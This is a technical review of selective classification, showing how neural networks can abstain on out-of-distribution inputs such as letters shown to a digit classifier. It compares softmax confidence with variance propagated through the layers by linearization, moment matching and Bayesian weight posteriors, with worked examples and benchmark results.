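# Abstaining on out-of-distribution inputs with propagated predictive variance

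## What it means for a neural network to abstain

In selective prediction, a model may abstain on some inputs. When a neural network abstains, it makes no prediction and hands the input to a fallback, such as a person. Engineers want this option where errors can cause serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or driving, and where a slower but more reliable fallback can handle the hard cases.

A network that reads handwritten digits receives a small image and returns one of ten labels, 0 to 9. Given an image of the letter K, it can still only return a digit, so its answer is wrong. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, tested this case by training a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then mixing 10,000 MNIST test images with 10,000 letters from EMNIST, a collection in the same format. A network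 that must always answer gets at least half of these 20,000 images wrong, while one that may abstain could in principle make no errors, by declining every letter and reading every digit correctly.

The digits here are in-distribution because they come from the same distribution as the training data, while the letters are out-of-distribution. To abstain on letters but not digits, the network needs a number for each input that tends to be higher for letters. One candidate is the variance of the output, which we can compute by placing a probability distribution on the input or the network's weights and propagating it through the layers.

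### Coverage and selective risk

The standard formal object is the selective classifier, which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined as a pair (f, g). Here f is an ordinary classifier and g is a selection function. If g(x) = 1, the pair outputs f(x); if g(x) = 0, it abstains. (Their definition also lets g take values in between, as a probability of answering.) Two quantities describe how such a pair performs:

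- coverage: φ = E[g(x)]
- selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

E is the average over inputs x and their true labels y, and ℓ is a loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. On a finite test set, both can be computed by counting.

Suppose a classifier answers ten inputs and gets three wrong, an error rate of 3/10. If it instead rejects the three inputs it is least certain about, and two of the errors are among them, it answers seven inputs and gets one wrong. Coverage, the fraction of inputs answered, falls from 1 to 0.7, and selective risk, the error rate on answered inputs, falls from 3/10 to 1/7, or about 14%. Someone else must handle the three rejected inputs, including one the classifier had right. Rejecting three inputs at random would on average have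 left the error rate at 3/10, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of which inputs to reject.

In practice g usually comes from an uncertainty score, a single number per input. The model answers when the score is at or below a threshold τ and abstains when it is above. This also works for regression, where the output is a quantity instead of a class. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) gives the variance of an ensemble of networks as one possible score. Many papers instead use a confidence score, which is an uncertainty score with the sign reversed.

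The order in which the score ranks the inputs determines which ones the classifier accepts at a given coverage. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy with no abstention is a, the ideal has an accuracy of 1 at any coverage up to a, and a/c at a higher coverage c. In the ten-input example, a is 0.7, so a perfect ordering would make no errors at coverage 0.7, while the actual ordering's accuracy there is lower by 1/7. Rabanser and Papernot trace such shortfalls to noise in the labels, a model too weak for the task, bad ordering, small samples, and a remainder that includes shifts in the data. Rescaling the score without changing its order cannot reduce these shortfalls, because the classifier still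 accepts the same inputs at every coverage. Gradually loosening the threshold gives a curve of selective risk against coverage, and the area under that curve summarizes the score's performance in one number.

### Two reasons to abstain

A digit classifier has good reason to abstain on a smudged stroke that could be a 4 or a 9, and also on the letter K, which isn't a digit. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call the first case ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection.

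Ambiguity can arise even for inputs that resemble the training data. The classes may overlap, so that the same image is sometimes one digit and sometimes the other, or the chosen kind of model may be unable to represent the true boundary. More training data does not fix either problem. Novelty arises when an input is unlike the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list several sources: situations that the training set happened to omit, broken sensors, inputs that an adversary built to mislead, and gradual drift in the world where the model is used. A model may be perfectly accurate everywhere it has data and still have no basis for an answer on these novel inputs.

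The difference between novelty and ambiguity also affects where the rejector can sit. A novelty check can be a separate filter in front of the classifier, since it only has to compare the input with the training set. Ambiguity depends on how the classifier responds to the input, so a rejector for it has to use the classifier's output. A rejector based on propagated variance is of this second kind, because the variance comes from the classifier itself. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that such a rejector is only as good as its confidence measure. In the digit case, that measure also has to detect novel inputs, as a separate filter would.

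Some methods distinguish between two reasons for abstaining, ambiguity and novelty. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use conformal prediction, which measures how unusual the input would look compared with earlier examples under each possible label, and keeps the labels under which it does not look too unusual. With two classes, the classifier answers only when exactly one label remains. Keeping both labels signals ambiguity, and keeping neither signals novelty. The error guarantee assumes that every ordering of the examples is equally likely, which would not hold if a run of letters suddenly appeared among the digits.

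A single variance score puts the smudged 4 and the letter K on the same scale, and the network abstains on either one if its score exceeds a single threshold. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, treat the two tasks together and show that the best possible rule also depends on how much more likely an input is under the out-of-distribution source than under the training distribution. Some out-of-distribution inputs also look just like training inputs. For example, EMNIST contains the letter O, and a handwritten O can be identical to a zero.

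### Logits, softmax and the simplest baseline

Before any variance enters, an ordinary classifier already produces something that looks like a confidence. Its last layer computes one raw number for each class, the logit, written z₁ to z₁₀ for the ten digits. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The classifier picks the class with the largest p. If the top logit is 4, one rival's is 2 and the other eight are 0, the top class gets a probability of about 0.78. Raising the top logit to 6 increases that probability to 0.96. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, modest changes in them can push the result close to certainty. And because the ten probabilities must sum to 1, no output can indicate that an image is none of the ten digits. The closest is 10% for every class, which requires all ten logits to be equal.

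The simplest rule for abstaining is to reject an input when its largest softmax probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well this works in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. One of their networks was a small MNIST classifier with an error rate of 1.69%. Its top probability averaged 92% on typeface letters from the notMNIST dataset and 91% on random noise, both higher than the 86% average on digits it misclassified.

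Taken at face value, these numbers are useless as confidences, but their ordering still carried information because correctly read digits tended to score even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the ordering by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen out-of-distribution one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 85% for the letters, 90% for the noise, and 97% for separating correctly read digits from misread ones. The baseline was therefore better at detecting ambiguity than at detecting these letters, though it did better than guessing on both.

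*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the maximum softmax probability as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to surpass. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and found no clear winner. Anyone who proposes a score that needs more computation, such as propagated variance, has to show that it improves on the softmax probability, which the network already computes.

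### From Chow's rule to deep networks

The reject option is much older than deep learning. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow studied machines that read printed characters blurred by wear and noise, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss, or the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rejection rule and the general relation between error and rejection rates.

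Chow's rule follows from comparing expected losses. Let an error have a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection ε. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejecting is better whenever 1 − p is greater than ε. If handing a character to a clerk has a tenth of the loss of an error, the machine should reject whenever p is below 0.9. Engineers often can't assign a loss to rejection, so they instead fix the selective risk they will tolerate or the coverage they need. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, a threshold on the expected loss at each input. The maximum-softmax baseline is Chow's rule with the network's estimate in place of the true probability. A digit classifier shown a letter may estimate a probability of 92% for one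 digit, even though the true probability of every digit is zero.

El-Yaniv and Wiener, who introduced the term "selective classification", asked how much coverage a learner can keep if it must never be wrong. They assumed noise-free labels and a set of candidate classifiers that contains the true one. Their strategy finds every candidate that fits the training sample perfectly and answers only where all of these agree. Since the true classifier is among them, an agreed answer cannot be wrong. No other strategy that guarantees zero error can have greater coverage, and with a finite set of candidates the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the sample size. With an infinite set, coverage can fall to zero. For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution on which any error-free learner must reject every input.

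Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the idea to deep learning. They took an already trained network and searched for the threshold that keeps selective risk below a chosen level with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was 93.5% accurate with no abstention. With a target error of 1%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, it answered about 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The guarantee holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the sample that set the threshold, so it does not cover cases such as letters shown to a digit reader.

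Two years later, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained the classifier and its selection function together in *SelectiveNet*, instead of adding a threshold afterwards. Researchers still use both approaches with language models, which can abstain by not answering a question. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that the apparent advantage of training a model to abstain comes largely from better answers, and much less from better choices of when to abstain.

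### Two sources of output variance

In their 2017 experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv tested variance as an uncertainty score alongside the top softmax probability. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times on one input while randomly switching off units, and measured the variance of the top class's output. The two scores performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. On the larger ImageNet dataset, variance did clearly worse, with an error rate above 20% at 60% coverage, compared with 10% for softmax. However, all of these test images were in-distribution, while the case for variance rests mainly on out-of-distribution inputs.

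Output variance can come from input noise or from uncertainty about the weights. With input noise, the network receives x + ε instead of a single image x, where ε is random and stands for measurement error or a perturbation the engineer chose. The spread of the output then reflects how sharply the network's function changes around x. Weight uncertainty arises because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. A distribution over the weights represents what the data left undetermined, and the output variance measures how much predictions for x vary across those settings. This is similar to El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule of answering only where all the candidates that fit the data give the same prediction, but variance is graded rather than all-or-nothing.

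The hypothesis is that either variance is higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so that one threshold would reject the letters and keep the digits. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) argues that uncertainty about the weights shrinks with more data, so it should be lower for an image that resembles many training images. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) provides early evidence for this. Weight uncertainty in its models fell as the training set grew and rose on unrelated test sets, while the noise they attributed to the data itself stayed roughly constant.

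The argument for input noise is less direct. Petersen and colleagues reason that penalising the output variance during training will lower it on the training data, while the variance on other data will tend to stay larger. This is a reason to expect a difference in networks trained with the penalty, but it hardly applies to networks trained without it, because nothing in ordinary training specifically lowers the variance on familiar inputs.

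Weight uncertainty is also limited by its dependence on the prior, the assumption made before training about which functions are plausible. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out that the prior strongly affects how much the networks that fit the training data disagree. Far from that data, little else determines their disagreement.

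## Computing output variance from noise on the input

Let the noise ε on an input x have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of the noise on each pixel, and the other entries hold the covariances between pixels. Many experiments use Σ = σ²I, which means independent noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel. A variance-based uncertainty score is computed from the covariance matrix of the logits f(x + ε), where f is the network.

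Monte Carlo sampling can estimate this matrix to any accuracy, but it converges slowly. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, tested it on a small network that predicts the state of health of lithium-ion batteries. As theory predicts, the error fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so each additional correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs. Exact calculation is impractical for a deep network because, as Petersen and colleagues point out, its runtime grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Researchers instead approximate one layer at a time, computing the mean and covariance of each layer's outputs from those of its inputs.

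### Affine layers

A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix A and adds a bias vector b. If the input has mean μ and covariance Σ, the output has

- mean: Aμ + b
- covariance: AΣAᵀ

Both formulas are exact, and a Gaussian input gives a Gaussian output. They also cover convolutions and average pooling, which are affine maps as well. For a single output a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, the covariance formula reduces to the variance of a weighted sum:

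a₁²·Var(x₁) + a₂²·Var(x₂) + 2a₁a₂·Cov(x₁, x₂)

Full propagation keeps the covariance term, so a layer of n units needs an n × n matrix, or a million numbers for 1,000 units. Marginal propagation drops the term and stores only the n variances, or 1,000 numbers for the same layer, but the dropped term is rarely zero. Even if the noise on every pixel is independent, two first-layer units that take the same pixel as input have correlated values, and marginal propagation treats them as independent from then on.

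### Moment matching through a ReLU

The network applies a nonlinear function between affine layers, usually the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The ReLU's output for a Gaussian input is not Gaussian, because all the probability below zero moves to exactly zero while the part above zero keeps its shape.

Moment matching replaces this lopsided distribution by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The formulas appear in Frey and Hinton (1998), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, a paper about generative models rather than about the uncertainty of a fixed classifier. Let the incoming value have mean μ and standard deviation s. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and d(t) for its density at t. The outgoing value then has

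- mean: m = μ·Φ(μ/s) + s·d(μ/s)
- variance: v = (μ² + s²)·Φ(μ/s) + μ·s·d(μ/s) − m²

If μ is many standard deviations above zero, Φ is close to 1 and d is close to 0, so the mean and variance barely change. If μ is far below zero, the mean and variance both approach zero. At μ = 0 and s = 1, the mean is 0.40 and the variance is 0.34.

Gast and Roth (2018) used these formulas to convert ordinary image networks in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*. They place independent Gaussian noise on each pixel and replace every layer with a version whose inputs and outputs are a mean and a variance per unit. One pass then gives the output variances, with no extra weights to train. (Their printed variance formula has μ where it should have μ².) The method computes only marginal variances because it treats the units of each layer as independent, and Gast and Roth acknowledge that the true activations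 may not be independent.

Full moment matching also needs the covariance between every two ReLU outputs, which is a harder integral. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) expresses this covariance as an infinite series in powers of the incoming covariance c. The leading term, c·Φ(μ₁/s₁)·Φ(μ₂/s₂), is the incoming covariance times each unit's probability of being active. Two papers from January 2026 gave closed formulas. Thompson and McCrory derived one for the ReLU from standard one- and two-dimensional normal integrals. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, covered the ReLU, the sine, the GELU (a smoothed ReLU) and two other functions. Their formulas also handle residual layers, which add a layer's input back to its output. The input and output are correlated, which marginal methods usually ignore.

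### Linearization and the Jacobian

Linearization replaces each nonlinear function with its tangent at the mean of its input. For a ReLU, the tangent has slope 1 if the mean is positive and slope 0 if it is negative. A unit therefore passes on its mean and variance unchanged if the mean is positive, and passes on zero for both if it is negative. Petersen and colleagues built their method, stable distribution propagation, on this rule.

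Because a tangent touches its function at the mean, the propagated mean at every layer equals the value that an ordinary run of the network computes. The tangent of layer i is then just its Jacobian Jᵢ at the point that the ordinary run reaches. After one layer the covariance is J₁ΣJ₁ᵀ, after two it is J₂J₁ΣJ₁ᵀJ₂ᵀ, and each further layer adds a factor on both sides. By the chain rule, the product of all the layer Jacobians is the Jacobian J of the whole network at x, so

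Σ_y = JΣJᵀ

This avoids building a covariance matrix for any hidden layer but still accounts for all the covariances. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes has a Jacobian with 7,840 entries, while a covariance matrix for the pixels alone has more than 600,000. Petersen and colleagues say that computing J takes about as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer, so the digit classifier needs about ten. Moment matching can't use this shortcut, because the mean and variance of each ReLU's output depend on its input variance.

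With Σ = σ²I, the formula becomes σ²JJᵀ. The variance of a logit is then σ² times the squared length of its gradient with respect to the image, so it measures how steeply the logit changes around x. Changing σ multiplies the variances for all images by the same factor, so ranking images by linearized variance gives the same order for every σ, and any threshold scales by that factor too.

Researchers disagree on whether the unchanged mean is an advantage. Petersen and colleagues argue that it is, because the method then works on already trained networks, where the shifted means of moment matching lead to poor predictions. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, study uncertainty in the weights and prefer the shift, since without it the propagated activations are the same as the ordinary network's. For input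 noise, the better choice plausibly depends on what the noise represents. If it models real measurement error, the average output under noise differs from f(x), and moment matching estimates that average. If the engineer adds noise only to obtain a score, leaving the mean unchanged keeps the network's original prediction.

### A network worked by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is small enough to compute by hand. It has no biases, and its weight matrices are

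- W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, 0]]
- W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

with a ReLU between them. The input is x = (1, 1), and the noise has σ = 1 on each coordinate, so Σ is the identity matrix.

An ordinary run gives hidden values W₁x = (2, 1). Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them alone, and the outputs are (2 + 1, 2 − 1) = (3, 1). With both slopes equal to 1, the Jacobian is the product of the two weight matrices:

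J = W₂W₁ = [[2, 1], [0, 1]]

Linearization with full covariances then gives

Σ_y = JJᵀ = [[5, 1], [1, 1]]

The first output has variance 5 and the second has variance 1. We can confirm this because the network computes 2x₁ + x₂ and x₂ as long as both hidden units stay active. The noise on x₁ reaches the second output twice, with opposite signs, and cancels.

Marginal propagation does not account for the cancellation. The hidden variances are 1 + 1 = 2 and 1, and every entry of W₂ has a square of 1, so each output gets a variance of 2 + 1 = 3. That is too low for the first output and too high for the second, and the equal variances do not show that one logit is much more uncertain than the other. The gap between the logits equals 2x₁ and has variance 4, but adding the two marginal variances gives 6. The pairwise probability, meaning the chance that one logit exceeds the other, depends on the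 gap's variance.

Linearization has an error of its own here, because noise with σ = 1 sometimes switches a hidden unit off. This happens in about 19% of draws. The closed formulas of Thompson and McCrory give the exact means, variances and covariance, since the values that enter the only ReLU layer really are Gaussian:

| Method | Output means | Variance of output 1 | Variance of output 2 | Covariance |
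|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearization, full | 3, 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Linearization, marginal | 3, 1 | 3 | 3 | dropped |
| Moment matching, marginal | 3.13, 0.97 | 2.49 | 2.49 | dropped |
| Moment matching, full (exact here) | 3.13, 0.97 | 4.08 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

In this network, dropping the covariances causes more error than linearizing. The contrast is even sharper at σ = 0.1, where the hidden values lie at least ten standard deviations above zero. Units then almost never switch off, and full linearization gives variances of 0.05 and 0.01, correct to many decimal places. Marginal propagation still gives 0.03 for both. Reducing the noise fixes the linearization error in a ReLU network, except where a hidden value is exactly zero, but not the error from dropping the covariances.

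### Cauchy noise

The "stable" in stable distribution propagation refers to families of distributions that are closed under addition. The Gaussian family is stable because the sum of two independent Gaussians is Gaussian. The Cauchy family is also stable, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance, so moment matching cannot handle Cauchy noise. Linearization can handle it because it only has to shift the location x₀ and rescale γ, which measures the width of the distribution.

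For a weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables, the scales add after each is multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, giving |a₁|γ₁ + |a₂|γ₂ for two variables. For a whole network, this becomes γ_y = |J|γ, where |J| is the Jacobian with every entry replaced by its absolute value. In the network above, noise of scale 1 on both inputs produces output scales of 2 + 1 = 3 and 0 + 1 = 1. Here too, the full Jacobian must be computed before taking absolute values. Taking them layer by layer would give 3 and 3, because terms of opposite sign could no longer cancel.

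### What the optimality theorem covers

Petersen and colleagues justify the tangent rule with their Theorem 1, which states that when a Gaussian value passes through a single ReLU, linearization gives the Gaussian closest to the true result in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A point mass counts as a Gaussian with zero variance.

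The proof compares what each candidate misses. The true result is zero with probability p₀, and the remaining probability is spread over the positive numbers.

- If μ is positive, p₀ is less than ½. The unchanged Gaussian matches the true result everywhere above zero and is wrong only about p₀. Any other Gaussian with a positive variance also has no mass at zero, so it is off by at least p₀. A point mass at zero is off by 1 − p₀, which is more than ½.
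- If μ is negative, p₀ is more than ½. Now a point mass at zero is off by only 1 − p₀, while every Gaussian with a positive variance is off by at least p₀.

The argument uses only the side of zero on which the median falls, so it holds for Cauchy noise too.

A close match in total variation does not imply an accurate variance. With s = 1, linearization gives a unit with mean −0.1 a variance of 0 and a unit with mean +0.1 a variance of 1, while the true variances are 0.30 and 0.38. As the mean crosses zero, the true variance rises smoothly through 0.34, while the linearized one jumps from 0 to 1. A small change in an image can therefore switch a unit's whole contribution to the output variance on or off. Kuang and Lin also note that the theorem covers one neuron, so it gives no guarantee for a layer of correlated units or for several layers in a row.

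### Accuracy tests

Petersen and colleagues tested how well the approximations hold up in deeper networks. They trained ten networks on Iris, a classic dataset that gives four measurements of each flower and asks for one of three species. The hidden layers had 100 units each. They ran a million noisy samples through each network to obtain the true output distribution, and scored a method by how much its Gaussian overlapped with the truth, where 1 is perfect. One competitor was DVIA, an approximate form of full moment matching from 2019. With four ReLU layers, the average overlaps were:

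| Noise σ | Linearization, full | DVIA | Gaussian fitted to 1,000 samples | Linearization, marginal | Moment matching, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The top two rows matter most in practice, since noise with σ = 10 is larger than any iris measurement in centimetres. In every row, whether propagation is full or marginal matters far more than whether it uses linearization or moment matching.

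Both marginal methods estimate the standard deviations at only about 1% to 5% of their true size. Kuang and Lin give a simple example of this underestimation. If m hidden units all copy the same noisy input and the output is their average, the output equals the input and has the same variance. A marginal method treats the m copies as independent, so it divides the variance by m. The Iris networks probably resemble this case, because each layer's 100 units all respond to the same four noisy inputs.

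Underestimating variance by the same factor on every input would not affect a rule that only ranks inputs by variance. But in the Iris networks, the average factor for one of the three outputs was up to about 1.8 times that for another. The published averages don't show how much the factor varies between flowers. The digits-and-letters test gives more direct evidence about the ranking.

Which of the full methods is more accurate depends on depth. With a single ReLU layer, DVIA matched linearization at σ = 0.1 and was more accurate at higher noise, with an overlap of 0.90 against 0.86 at σ = 10. With 24 ReLU layers and σ = 1, linearization had the higher overlap, 0.76 against 0.62, although results varied a lot between networks. The methods also tend to err in opposite directions. In the four-layer networks at σ = 10, linearization's standard deviations were 2.0 to 2.3 times the true values,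 and DVIA's were 0.6 to 0.7 times. Part of linearization's overestimate may come from the jump in the ReLU's slope at zero. Under heavy noise, the mean of each incoming value is small compared with its standard deviation s. If half the means are positive, linearization gives the units an average variance of 0.5s², while the true value is about 0.34s².

### What the overlap score rewards

At σ = 1, a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 samples has an overlap of 0.79 with the true output, below the 0.87 of linearization, even though its mean and covariance should be nearly right. More sampling is unlikely to help, since 100 samples also gave 0.79. (The paper's main comparison prints the scores for five samples under the heading of 100, which makes sampling look worse than it was.) Linearization probably scores higher because the true output is far from Gaussian, so a Gaussian with the wrong variance can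 overlap with it more than one with the right variance. The overlap score and the theorem both rest on total variation, so they favour linearization for the same reason.

The advantage disappears under the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the four-layer networks at σ = 1, this distance was 6.4 for DVIA, 6.6 for linearization and 21.4 for marginal moment matching.

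Kuang and Lin measured the accuracy of the mean and covariance more directly, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each method's Gaussian and the Gaussian with the true mean and covariance. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. They tested random networks from 36 designs, each at three levels of input noise. At the highest level, the median divergence of linearization was about 340 times that of exact moment matching. At the lowest level, where linearization should do best, moment matching still had the lower divergence in all 32 cases with a finite result.

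Their theory explains the second finding for smooth functions such as the sine or the GELU. Linearization misses the shift in the mean that curvature causes, so halving the noise cuts its error by a factor of about four. Exact moment matching includes that shift, and the same halving cuts its error by a factor of about sixteen. The proof does not apply to the ReLU because it has a kink.

When the uncertainty score is the variance itself, the comparison by mean and covariance is more relevant, and it favours full moment matching. But Kuang and Lin did not test large networks, and they have no formula for the softmax, so their method does not cover the attention layers of a transformer either.

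### Larger networks and real measurements

Petersen and colleagues also tested a larger network, the 18-layer image classifier ResNet-18, but compared only its predicted classes. They added noise to 500 CIFAR-10 photographs and, for each one, compared the true distribution of predicted classes with the distribution each method implied. At σ = 0.01, the average total variation distance was 0.0007 for full linearization, 0.003 for marginal linearization and 0.021 for marginal moment matching. At σ = 0.1, the three were much closer, at 0.037, 0.049 and 0.044 respectively. The marginal methods look far better here than on Iris, perhaps because small noise rarely changes the predicted class, so even a badly wrong variance has little effect on this measure.

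All of these tests take the noise as given. Petersen and colleagues also tested whether propagated variance reflects the errors a model makes, using eight regression datasets and intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals based on propagated input noise alone covered between 91% and 95% of the test points and were the narrowest on three datasets. The best results came from adding the propagated variance to the output of a network that also predicts the noise in its target, which gave intervals that covered 94% or 95% on every dataset and were the narrowest on five. This suggests that input noise captures part of a model's error, at least when the test data resemble the training data, but misses another part that a network can learn to predict.

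### Runtime and memory

Full covariances take time. Petersen and colleagues timed one pass through CIFAR-10 on a single graphics processor, in seconds:

| Network | Plain | Marginal linearization | Marginal moment matching | Full linearization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional network | 6.29 | 6.31 | 6.33 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 9.85 | 28.5 | 30.7 | 251 |

For the ResNet-18, full linearization takes about 25 times as long as a plain run, so Monte Carlo sampling could draw roughly 25 samples in the same time. Marginal linearization takes about three times as long as a plain run. DVIA required too much computation to time on either network. Even for their MNIST network, Petersen and colleagues estimate that one DVIA pass would take more computation than 12,500 ordinary passes, because DVIA carries an n × n matrix through each layer.

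Memory is the tighter limit for transformers, which split an image or text into many tokens and represent each one by a long vector. A common image model turns an image into 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. Keeping a covariance matrix for each token multiplies the memory by 768, and also keeping covariances between tokens multiplies it by about 150,000. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore propagate only variances. For input noise, the Jacobian method avoids these matrices, but it needs about one backward pass per output, which is fast for ten classes but slow for thousands.

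### Beyond layer-by-layer Gaussians

Even with exact formulas for each layer, moment matching is approximate because it treats the inputs to every ReLU layer as Gaussian, and from the second ReLU layer on they no longer are. Kuang and Lin constructed a small network in which this approximation causes a large error. Its hidden unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and its output unit is nonzero only when the hidden value exceeds 3, so the output is always zero. Moment matching replaces the hidden value with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 about 2% of the time. It therefore gives the output a positive variance, and increasing the output weight can make this error arbitrarily large.

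*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by tracking higher-order cumulants as well as means and covariances. These cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. In random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the resulting estimates of the mean output were more accurate than Monte Carlo sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the squared error.

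Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, scales at most as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is their width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. If so, the Gaussian assumption should work best in wide, shallow networks. This fits the Iris results, where DVIA became less accurate with depth. However, the main experiments use random weights and average over inputs centred at zero, while an uncertainty score needs the variance around one image in a trained network.

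An engineer who needs a guarantee can bound the output distribution instead of approximating it. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is exactly affine within each one. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) use this in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* to compute upper and lower limits on the probability that an output falls below any given value. They bound the noise density above and below with piecewise polynomials, which they can integrate exactly over each region. The limits hold as long as the noise stays within a range fixed in advance, and finer pieces bring them as close together as desired. In some of their tests, estimates from large Monte Carlo simulations fell outside the limits and so were wrong. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs times the number of layers, and one of the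 worked examples is a 12-neuron network that takes only two of the four iris measurements as input.

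## Computing output variance from uncertainty about the weights

With input noise, the engineer chooses the covariance matrix that goes into the network. With weight uncertainty, that matrix has to come from training.

### How a distribution over the weights arises

Let θ stand for all the weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the distribution over the weights after training:

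p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the prior, and p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the training labels. Normalizing this product requires integrating over all the weights, which is impractical for a deep network. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior with a Gaussian, fitted either during or after training.

The Laplace approximation works on a network that has finished training. The loss L, which is the negative logarithm of the product above, has a minimum at the trained weights θ*. Its slope is zero there, so near the minimum it is shaped like a bowl:

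L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The software paper *laplax* (Weber, Mucsányi et al., 2025) explains that negating and exponentiating the quadratic approximation to the loss around θ* gives a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weights well and the variance is small. In flat directions, only the prior limits the variance.

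The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. Even a small digit classifier with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units has about 109,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 12 billion entries. Practical methods keep only the diagonal, keep only the directions of highest curvature, or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

Variational training instead learns the Gaussian while the network trains. It looks for the distribution q(θ) that minimises

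λ · E_q[average loss] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours weights that fit the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the prior, and it keeps q from becoming narrower than the data justify. The constant λ is usually the number of training examples.

For years this worked poorly on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, made it practical with an optimizer called IVON, which stores a mean m and a standard deviation σ for every weight. At each step IVON draws a set of weights from the current distribution and computes the usual gradient there. It uses this gradient to move the means and also to update h, a running estimate of the curvature of the loss for each weight. The standard deviation is then

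σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

where δ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior. With a million training examples and h + δ = 0.01, σ is 0.01, and four times as many examples would halve it. As in the Laplace approximation, the variance is one over the curvature, but IVON averages the curvature over the whole distribution instead of measuring it at one point.

Training with IVON takes almost the same amount of computation as training with AdamW, a standard optimizer. Shen and colleagues trained a 773-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 from scratch with each optimizer, and the model trained with IVON predicted new text slightly better. The main computational burden has therefore moved from training the network to using it.

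### Why sampling is costly

To use the distribution over weights, one draws many sets of weights, runs the network once with each, and averages the predictions. Shen and colleagues average 64 runs for each prediction. A driving system that has to answer in real time can rarely complete that many.

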